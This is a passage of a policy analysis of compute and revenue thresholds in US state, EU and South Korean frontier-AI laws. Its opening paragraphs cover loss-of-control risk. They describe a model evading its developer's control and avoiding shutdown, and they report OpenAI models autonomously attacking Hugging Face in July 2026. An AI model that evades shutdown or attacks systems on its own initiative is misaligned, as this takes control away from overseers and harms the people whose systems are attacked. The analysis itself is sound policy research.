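SB 53 also covers the risk that a model will evade the control of its developer or user. A model's strength relative to the frontier matters more for this risk than for the other two. A virus spreads regardless of which AI models its victims have, but a system trying to avoid being shut down has to outmanoeuvre people who are looking for it, and they can use newer models to detect intrusions and trace copies. A system two years behind the frontier would probably fail wherever people were watching for it.

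That last condition may not always hold. Nobody at Moonshot can watch what a copy of Kimi K3 does on a stranger's computer, and thousands of people may give their copies tools and instructions with little supervision. A failure that is very unlikely for any one user becomes more likely to happen somewhere as the number of users grows. Whether that failure becomes a catastrophe depends on how much damage the system can do before someone notices.

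There is less evidence about loss of control than about the other dangers. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether gpt-oss-120b could improve itself, because they thought it was far from the High level and that extra training was unlikely to change this. AISI's simulated networks test whether a model can carry out an attack it has been told to make, not whether it would start one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative, but those were frontier models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, according to The Decoder. For now, loss of control gives legislators a weaker reason to cover models behind the frontier than cyberattack or biology does.

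### Using the interval to prepare

If leading companies reach a dangerous ability first, everyone else gets some warning. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting an ability becomes less practical as more developers acquire it, so society should also work to limit the harm it causes once it has spread. Some measures help avoid a harmful use, some defend against it, and others repair the damage. To protect a hospital from hackers, for example, a company that rents out computing might check who its customers are, the hospital might fix its software, and staff might keep backups so they can restore patient records.

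Anthropic tried to use such a buffer with Mythos Preview. It gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic predicted that defenders would eventually benefit more than attackers, because they could use such models to fix flaws before releasing new code, but it admitted that the transition might be "tumultuous".

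If this works, it weakens the case for covering smaller developers later. A startup that reaches Mythos Preview's abilities in 2028 may find that software companies have already repaired most of the flaws its model can detect. In that case, legislators who looked only at the model's abilities would overestimate the danger.

The main reply is that some defences take longer to put in place than an ability takes to spread. If a defence takes *D* months and the ability spreads after *L* months, people remain exposed for *D* − *L* months. If *L* is six months, which is in the middle of AISI's range for open-weight hacking ability, a two-week software fix is ready well before the ability spreads. A water company that needs three years to replace its old control systems would be exposed for 30 months.

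Biology can be worse than this formula suggests, because some defensive work cannot start until there is an outbreak. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Defenders can use the interval to stockpile protective equipment or improve ventilation, but they cannot make a vaccine against a pathogen they have not identified.

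Organisations may not act even when they are warned. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC urged them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they could not monitor or repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, acknowledged that none of the advice was new. Organisations that have put off following it for years may not do so in six months, and a power company cannot simply disconnect a system it needs to supply electricity.

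Anthropic's optimism also assumes that attackers and defenders will reach a new equilibrium, which they have not yet had time to do. Frontier models went from breaking into a weakly defended simulated network in April 2026 to breaking into a hardened one by December, and AISI saw no sign that progress would slow, according to The Jakarta Post. A company still preparing for attacks like The Last Ones may now have to prepare for attacks like Zero Energy.

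Slowing the spread of an ability would give defenders more time, but how much this helps depends on how long their defences take to put in place. Suppose a law made an ability take twelve months to spread instead of six. The water company would be exposed for 24 months instead of 30. A hospital that needed ten months to replace its vulnerable equipment would finish two months before the ability spread, instead of being exposed for four months.

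## What happens to a fixed threshold as AI development changes?

A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations will cover more models every year, because developers keep spending more on training. But better methods let developers build more capable models each year without reaching the threshold. DeepSeek's main models of 2026 each used less than a tenth of 10^26 operations in pre-training, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois probably don't cover them.

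### Bigger budgets and better methods

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a developer whose largest training run takes 10^25 operations would cross the states' threshold in about 17 months (ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years).

Most of that growth comes from spending. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computing each year, so a developer with a fixed budget would need roughly seven to nine years to cross the threshold. Marsh Street, the invented startup, went from 3 × 10^25 operations to 1.2 × 10^26 in three years. Cheaper chips would have multiplied its computing by about 2.5 in that time, so it would also have had to raise its budget by about 60%.

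Better methods have the opposite effect. If a capability takes *F* operations today, and the computation it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year, a developer can train a model with that capability below a threshold *T* after:

t = ln(F/T) / ln(g) years

The largest training run Epoch knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. *F*/*T* is therefore about 5. Under the efficiency estimates discussed earlier, a developer could match Grok 4 without crossing the threshold after 18 months if *g* is 3, 11 months if it is 6, and 7 months if it is 16.

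The number of models covered by a fixed threshold can grow even as the models it misses become more capable. Suppose training methods become only 1.8 times as efficient each year, the lowest estimate Epoch cites. In 2030, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations could match one that would have needed about 1.9 × 10^27 in 2025, nearly four times as much as Grok 4. The saving might be smaller in practice, since some methods mainly help the largest training runs. Even so, the law could cover hundreds of models in 2030 and still leave out one more capable than any that existed in 2025.

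### How many models will cross 10^26?

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in July 2026, and that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It doesn't name the analysts, but the numbers match the projection Epoch AI published in May 2025.

Epoch first used trends in spending, chips and the length of training runs to project the size of the largest run in each future year. It then assumed that other models would fall below the largest one in roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counted how many would exceed 10^26. In the median scenario, the total rises from 10 models by 2026 to 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030.

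Epoch projects 61 models by 2030 if spending levels off and only one or two developers keep up with it, and 528 if investors pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster and many companies compete near the frontier. Even 61 is far more than a handful, so the general conclusion holds in either scenario.

Epoch has forecast the number of models but not the number of developers, and the state laws place duties on developers. Two hundred models could come from ten companies, roughly the ones the laws cover now, or from a hundred, including many of the small ones that California meant to spare. Epoch also counts each base model once, however many versions the company later makes from it. Developers must also publish a report when they substantially modify a frontier model, so a regulator could receive more reports than Epoch's totals suggest.

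Many of the newly covered models would be well behind the best. Epoch expects 10^26 operations to go from the frontier in 2025 to about average for a notable model in 2030, when only 11 models a year would use more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep" and identifies the Department of Technology's yearly review as California's way of addressing it. Raising the threshold would not limit the number of covered models for long. In Epoch's median scenario, the first models above 10^27 appear a year after the first above 10^26, and there are more than 100 of them by 2030.

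Nobody has a reliable current count to compare with the forecast. Epoch AI's list of 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations stops in mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude estimate speculative, as it does its estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If that estimate is right, GPT-5, one of the best models in the world, was not a "frontier model" under the law California enacted the month after its release.

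### Do the state laws cover leading open-weight models?

Most large models now use a design called "mixture of experts", which processes each token with only some of the model's weights. For such a model, the usual rule of thumb for training computation counts only the weights active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

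6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about 3% of the states' threshold. The same calculation works for later models whose developers have published both numbers, such as those in DeepSeek's reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives an earlier comparison.

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training operations | Share of 10^26 |
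|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | 4.3% |

All five appear to fall outside the three state laws. Crowell & Moring reads the laws as applying to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so the developers' location is not the reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active weights, would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, ten times as many as it was trained on.

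Even a tenfold cut in the threshold, to 10^25, would leave out most of these models. V4-Pro is just below that level and would cross it if DeepSeek's later training added a little over 3%, but the other four would remain well below.

The last two rows also show how quickly computation can become a poor guide to ability. V4.1-Flash took less than half the computation of V4-Pro and appeared only a few months later. DeepSeek reports that, before any later training, the two models have comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding ability. A law with a computation threshold set to cover V4-Pro because of its abilities could easily miss V4.1-Flash. However, these results come from DeepSeek's own tests, and the company acknowledges that V4.1-Flash trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

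The formula also gives the amount of training data a model of a given size would need to reach 10^26. The next table lists that amount for four more open-weight models, using the sizes given in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), *GLM-5* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). The last column assumes 45 trillion training tokens, the highest number in the previous table.

| Model | Active weights | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 | Operations with 45 trillion tokens |
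|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 160 trillion | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 321 trillion | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 417 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| K2-Horizon | 23 billion | 725 trillion | 6.2 × 10^24 |

These models probably fall outside the laws too, though this is least certain for Kimi K3. K2-Horizon is one of the smallest, yet its developers claim it ranks first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and using software tools. They say its main weakness is expert scientific reasoning, which someone making a biological weapon would probably need.

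A computing budget offers another way to check whether a model could have reached 10^26 operations. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a South Korean government project, describes pre-training planned around 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for about 70 days. To reach 10^26 operations in that time, each chip would have had to perform 32 quadrillion a second, about seven times its advertised speed for ordinary 8-bit calculations.

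None of these estimates includes reinforcement learning, in which a developer has the model attempt many tasks and rewards its successes. SB 53 counts the computation used for it, and New York's law also counts later modifications, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). V4-Pro would reach the threshold only if DeepSeek had used more than nine times as much computation after pre-training as during it, which seems unlikely. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 45 trillion tokens, that model would reach the threshold with only about two and a half times as much computation after pre-training as during it.

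It is also unclear which computation counts toward the threshold. DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of V4 for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then distilled them into a single model. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation, so a court would have to decide whether the specialists' training counts toward the final model's total.

These results support the third premise of the argument for later coverage, that existing laws will miss many of the models that acquire dangerous capabilities. Kimi K3 is the clearest case. It completed a simulated network attack in government tests, but it probably isn't a frontier model under any of the three laws.

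### Cost and revenue thresholds

Lawmakers can also set thresholds in dollars. SB 1047 included a $100 million threshold for training cost, and the California Assembly noted that only new legislation could change it.

A fixed cost threshold allows more computation each year as chips get cheaper. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today, and the price of computation falls by 30% a year. After three years the price is 34% of what it was (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the same money buys about 2.9 times as much computation.

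| Years from now | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $49 million | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $34 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 5 | $17 million | 5.9 × 10^26 |

Epoch's estimates of slower price declines imply that $100 million would buy 2.2 to 2.7 times as much computing after three years. Either way, a cost threshold exempts companies that reach 10^26 operations only because chips have become cheaper. In the third year of the example, SB 53's computing test would cover a startup that spent $35 million on a training run, but SB 1047 would not.

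The disadvantage of a cost threshold is that the effects of cheaper chips and better methods multiply. If methods also improve threefold a year, a developer in the third year could spend just under $100 million on a model that would have cost nearly $8 billion at the start. SB 1047 would have covered the $8 billion model but not an equally capable one three years later. A cost threshold therefore makes the gap described in finding (n) worse, unless developers respond to lower prices by spending more.

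SB 53's revenue test depends on a company's sales, so Pell, the invented company with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, has only the lighter duties no matter how capable its model is. If Pell earned the $60 million in 2026 and tripled its revenue every year, it would pass $500 million in 2028. Its full duties would begin in January 2029, because the act looks at the previous calendar year's revenue. If Pell published the model's weights and charged nothing for them, it might never reach $500 million, even with millions of users.

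If Pell had trained a model of the same quality with 8 × 10^25 operations, it would have no duties as a frontier developer, even if its revenue grew. Removing the revenue test would therefore help only with small companies that had done enormous training runs, and there are probably few of them at today's prices.

Inflation and growing demand for AI will gradually push more companies past $500 million in annual revenue, even if their models stay the same. For now, few companies meet the combined tests. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says New York's law applies in practice to a handful of major developers.

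### Does computation measure risk?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds* that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The 2026 paper also reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training. Someone could therefore substantially change V4-Pro's behavior with less than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the states' threshold.

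Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that computation is an imperfect measure and insufficient by itself, but think it is still one of the main tools regulators have. They consider it a mistake to argue about whether capability thresholds are better, because regulators can use both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which also supports regulating computing power, warned that progress in hardware and software would weaken many such rules over time.

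The two sides agree on much of the evidence, and the strength of Hooker's objection depends a good deal on how a law uses the threshold. If crossing it only prompts a regulator to examine a model, a mistake does little harm, and other tests can catch models the threshold misses. The state laws instead impose duties directly, and no official has to examine models below the threshold. The objection is therefore stronger against these laws than against the combination of tests Heim and Koessler recommend.

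How well computation tracks ability also depends on when developers trained the models. Epoch AI can estimate a language model's training computation from its test scores to within a factor of about 2.2 on average, so the two are related. But to do this, Epoch had to leave out older models that used computation less efficiently. A legislature that keeps the same threshold for five years applies it to older and newer models despite this kind of difference in efficiency.

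Heim and Koessler suggest "effective compute" as a promising alternative, which adjusts a model's training computation for the quality of its methods. For example, if V4.1-Flash matches V4-Pro, its effective compute by V4-Pro's standard is about 9.7 × 10^24, although DeepSeek used 4.3 × 10^24. This adjustment would keep the threshold from weakening as methods improve. But someone would have to measure that improvement, and published estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.8-fold to about 60-fold. Developers also could no longer work out before training, by simple multiplication, whether the law would apply.

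Reasoning models have since added another problem, because the computation they use to answer a question doesn't count towards the threshold. A model that writes a million tokens of reasoning instead of a thousand uses about a thousand times as much computation on the question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computation might make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it.

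DeepSeek's own results give this some support. With a larger reasoning budget, V4-Flash performs about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, though its pre-training used only a quarter as much computation. It still has less knowledge and does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks, so extra reasoning only partly substitutes for training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also acknowledges that a model of GPT-4's standard might make little use of 100,000 times more computation.

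Lawmakers cannot easily fix this by also counting the computation a model uses to answer questions. The same downloaded model might then be under the threshold for one user and over it for another, and its developer would have no way of knowing. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the possibility of keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower training threshold for some models. Developers could at least calculate their training computation in advance.

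### Who can check the number?

Developers of closed models rarely disclose how much computation they used, and Epoch AI says leading developers have been publishing fewer training details. In September 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still Grok 4's, from 14 months earlier. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one would have used more than 3 × 10^27 operations by then. Growth may have slowed, but it seems more likely that companies have trained models with more computation than Grok 4 without revealing enough for anyone to estimate how much.

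Estimates from test scores are too rough to show whether a model near the threshold is covered. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is off by a factor of 2.2, the true number could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. In one check, Epoch's method gave 4.6 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V2, which actually took 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computation they use on each question.

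As a result, outsiders know most about models that the laws probably don't cover. Anyone can estimate a DeepSeek model's training computation by multiplying numbers in the company's reports, but the public mostly has to trust OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to judge correctly which of their models have crossed the threshold. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish its training computation, even for a frontier model. A company that has never crossed the threshold, or wrongly believes that it hasn't, files nothing under the act that would prompt an official to check.

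## How do other AI laws allow their coverage to change?

The European Union lets its executive, the European Commission, change the computing threshold in its AI law and apply the law to individual models below it. South Korea's government can change its own threshold without a vote in parliament. New York and Illinois left such decisions to their legislatures, and New York's legislators repealed a clause on distilled models before it took effect. Congress could stop any state from extending its AI law.

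| Law | Who can change its coverage | Test | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The threshold should reflect the state of the art | No commitment to a change by April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, single models | Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel | Listed criteria, including ability and number of users | Panel appointed only in June 2026 |
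| New York RAISE Act | Legislature, though a state office can add reporting duties | Added duties must serve safety and transparency | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature, after yearly advice | None | First advice due by January 2029 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The government, by decree | No formula in the statute | Decree sets 10^26 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | Technical conditions, updated regularly | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

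### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which are similar to California's "foundation models", in two tiers. Every provider must document its models and have a copyright policy, though providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These providers do not get the open-source exemption.

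The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally put a model in the first tier if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can produce text, speech, images or video. A model enters the second tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). That threshold is a tenth of the American states' threshold, and there is no revenue test. Northgate, the invented company whose best model took 4 × 10^25 operations, has no duties in California, but its model would be in the EU's second tier. Marsh Street's model would be too, despite the company's $20 million in revenue.

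A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, but it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The EU therefore uses computation as a first filter that other evidence can override, somewhat as California's working group advised.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" by a delegated act. This is a regulation that the Commission writes under authority that the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) gave it in the original law. Either body can block a delegated act within three months, or six if it asks for more time, and either can revoke the authority.

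The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change, but they can justify changes in opposite directions. If a developer can reach a dangerous capability with a tenth of the computation, the Commission might lower the threshold to keep covering it. If cheaper chips let dozens of unremarkable companies exceed 10^25 operations, the Commission might raise it. The aim that thresholds should "reflect the state of the art" doesn't specify which direction to choose. The Commission could read it as an instruction to raise the threshold as the leading models use more computation, which would end coverage of older and cheaper models even if they had become no safer.

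Nearly all the reported pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold for AI models with systemic risk. In January 2025 the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold and related criteria by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). In July, independent experts who had helped write the EU's code of practice for these models called for a higher number, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025, *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code*). By September, France and Germany were pushing for an increase to ease the burden on local firms. MLex also reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

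France has an interest in whether the threshold for the upper tier is raised. If Mistral AI, its leading developer, trained Mistral Large 4 on 45 trillion tokens, the training took about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, just enough to put the model in that tier. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would take the model out of the tier, along with GPT-4 and probably Kimi K3.

The experts' position can be reconciled with concern about smaller models. A higher threshold would spare regulators from examining many ordinary models, and the Commission could still designate the few dangerous ones below it, provided someone is looking for them.

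The Commission told member states in September 2025 that it would brief them on its plans. In April 2026, more than fourteen months after France's request, it still had not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months.

### Adding a single model below the threshold

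The Commission can also decide that a particular model belongs in the upper tier even though its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, and Annex XIII of the act lists what it should consider:

- the number of weights, the training data and the computation used;
- what kinds of input and output the model handles;
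- its results on benchmarks, how independently it can act, how easily it learns new tasks and which tools it can use;
- how many businesses and individuals use it, with a high impact on the market presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would be a natural candidate for designation by the European Commission, because its pre-training used less than half the compute of the European threshold but its reported test results are close to those of the much larger V4-Pro. The Commission could rely on such results to designate the model, whereas California, New York and Illinois would each need a new law to cover it.

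The user numbers would be less help. Someone who downloads an open-weight model need not register with its developer, so thousands of companies could run V4.1-Flash without appearing in any count. The Commission's research service has published an outside study on measuring how widely a model is used, which it calls "reach". The study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, considers harms such as bias that become serious when very many people use the same model. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that this approach could increase the number of regulated providers and require regulators to learn to monitor social effects. Measuring reach would do little about the danger described in California's finding (n), since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if it has only 200 users.

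The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces the two grounds for an alert. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or that it "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The second ground does not depend on the model's size, so the panel could issue an alert about a small model without first proving that it rivals the largest ones. The Commission may then use its investigative powers to assess the problem.

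Alerts also help with models whose developers misjudge or conceal their training computation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission should be able to designate a model if it learns that the provider failed to notify the Commission. SB 53 gives no California official a comparable power.

However, the Commission appointed the panel late. The EU's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission was due to get its full enforcement powers. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. But it did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026 (*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that year.

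The panel has 60 experts, who serve two-year terms and whose duties include classifying models, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The Commission's own powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

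For open-weight models, even a quick designation may come too late. Suppose the panel spends three months testing a newly published model and finds that it gives expert help with cyberattacks. The Commission could make the developer assess the risks and might restrict the model's sale in Europe, but people would already have copies. Designation would do more good if the Commission could act before release, or if it led the developer to take more care with the next model.

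### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislators tried a different approach in the first version of the RAISE Act, which they passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, or a model distilled from one of those at a computing cost of over $5 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24, a twentieth of the main threshold.

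The RAISE Act placed duties only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Burgher Gray criticised the act for covering small companies that copy large ones. It gave the example of a startup with $30 million in capital that had spent $5 million on distillation and would therefore need a safety protocol. That startup could not have spent $100 million. A company that made only distilled models would have needed to train about twenty of them, at just over $5 million each, before it had any duties.

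The clause would mainly have affected large developers' own cheaper models. A company that trained a frontier model and then distilled it into a "mini" version would have had to include both in its safety work. Such distilled versions are among the models "behind the frontier" that SB 53's main duties do not cover.

Developers could get around it in several ways. The act counted only the cost of the final training run, and distillation can be cheap. Training a model with 32 billion weights on four billion tokens of a stronger model's answers takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, which would cost less than $1,000 at the same price. The definition also required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, so a developer could argue that a model that had kept only part of its teacher's ability didn't meet the definition.

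The teacher model also had to be a frontier model under the first definition, so training on answers from DeepSeek's R1 would not have counted, however capable the resulting model was. A developer that used a closed American model as the teacher might not have known whether its own model was covered, because leading companies rarely disclose how much computation they use in training.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's AI transparency law in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that she signed the amendment in March 2026. A revenue test replaced the spending test, and National Law Review describes its aim as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

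The amended text, which the New York State Senate published in its Assembly version, repeals the original article and does not mention distillation. It covers only foundation models, whereas the first version covered any AI model above the computing and cost thresholds, including one trained only to design proteins. But the amended text drops the $100 million cost condition and gives every frontier developer some duties. Pell, the invented company with $60 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, will have to publish basic reports under the amended text, though it might have escaped the first version if its computing had cost less than $100 million.

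### Could New York's new office restore the clause?

The amendment creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the office's rulemaking power "broad". The office may adopt the rules it needs to carry out the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency.

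That power probably doesn't extend to changing the threshold. The statute fixes both the 10^26 operations and the $500 million in revenue, and gives the office no authority to redefine either. Another section limits the act to frontier models. If the office ordered Northgate to write a safety framework, Northgate could cite those provisions.

A rule that brought back the distillation clause would be especially vulnerable. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's ban on smoking in many indoor places. The agency had general authority over public health, but the court thought it had made a policy choice that belonged to legislators, who had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. Legislators considered distilled models and took them out of the RAISE Act, so the office would find it harder to claim that it was only filling in details.

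The office has more freedom with companies the law already covers. It could probably require Pell to say more about its model's risks, or to send the state its plans for handling an incident. Such a rule would extend some of a large developer's duties to a small one without new legislation. However, the attorney general could not fine Pell for ignoring it, because those fines apply only to large frontier developers.

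It is less certain whether the office could demand information about a covered company's smaller models. The provision for adding reporting requirements mentions "information to facilitate safety and transparency" without limiting it to models above the threshold. But the section confining the act to frontier models suggests that the office could not.

### Illinois and South Korea

Illinois's SB 315 fixes the same two numbers and leaves any change to the legislature, which will receive recommendations from an agency every year. The first recommendations are due by January 2029, a year after the state's independent audits begin, so the agency could draw on some audit results, but only from large frontier developers.

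South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the government set the act's computation threshold by presidential decree. Developers must identify and reduce risks, and prepare for safety incidents, if their systems' total training computation reaches that threshold. The government set it at 10^26 operations. It can change the threshold by amending the decree, which requires cabinet discussion and a public comment period but no vote in the National Assembly.

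A Korean government could therefore cut the threshold to 10^25 within months, or raise it to 10^27 just as easily. The current threshold seems too high to cover the country's own developers. The planned computing budget for A.X K2, the model from a government-backed project, was far too small to reach it. A government that wants a domestic AI industry has some reason to keep the threshold where it is.

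### Federal thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American policy. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that size and to share their safety test results. It set a far lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

These were only starting values. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting officials responsible for defence, energy and intelligence. It did not specify whether the updates should widen or narrow coverage.

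The order's lower threshold for biological models dealt with a problem that the state laws leave open. Training Evo 2, the DNA model, took about twenty times that much compute, though far less than California's threshold. The nonprofit Arc Institute might have disputed that the order applied, because the order had its own definition of the models it covered and placed its reporting duty on companies. Still, the order shows that a regulator can set a low threshold for one risky field without also covering thousands of chatbots.

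The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. Evo 2 appeared the following month. Biden had created the thresholds without a vote in Congress, so Trump did not need one to abolish them.

### Could Congress stop the states?

Under the United States Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all, which is called pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models for ten years. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. It would have prevented California from passing SB 53 or extending it to smaller models.

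In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would pre-empt many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the group must persuade a court that a state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The threat of a lawsuit might still discourage state legislators from extending their laws to more companies.

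Congress had not passed a comparable law when Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's act in July 2026. He said at the signing that Congress and the president should enact one but had "so far been unwilling", according to the Daily Herald.

How much a future federal law would limit the states depends on its wording:

1. Congress could forbid states to regulate AI models of any kind. States could then neither keep their frontier laws nor extend them.
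2. It could forbid them to regulate "frontier models" and define these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. States would lose their current laws but might remain free to regulate everything smaller, unless a court decided that Congress had meant to leave those models unregulated.
3. It could set minimum duties and let states add to them. California could then lower its threshold whenever it liked.

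The second possibility would be strange, because a state could regulate Northgate's model but not a more powerful one from Google. Lawmakers who want to keep the option described in finding (n) should therefore read a federal bill's definitions at least as carefully as its duties.

The states have already agreed to defer to federal rules on some points. New York's office may accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of the state's own if the federal scheme is at least about as strict, though developers must still send the state copies. The Illinois act goes further. A developer that follows an approved federal standard counts as complying with the act to the extent that it meets that standard, but the agency can approve only a standard that includes independent audits. Neither arrangement changes which models the state law covers.

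Even without a federal law, the states influence one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release their models across the country. If California alone lowered its threshold, many companies elsewhere would have to comply or avoid California. But the wish for uniform rules can also discourage states from extending coverage. New York, for example, dropped its distillation clause to match California's law, which had none.

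### Agencies or legislatures?

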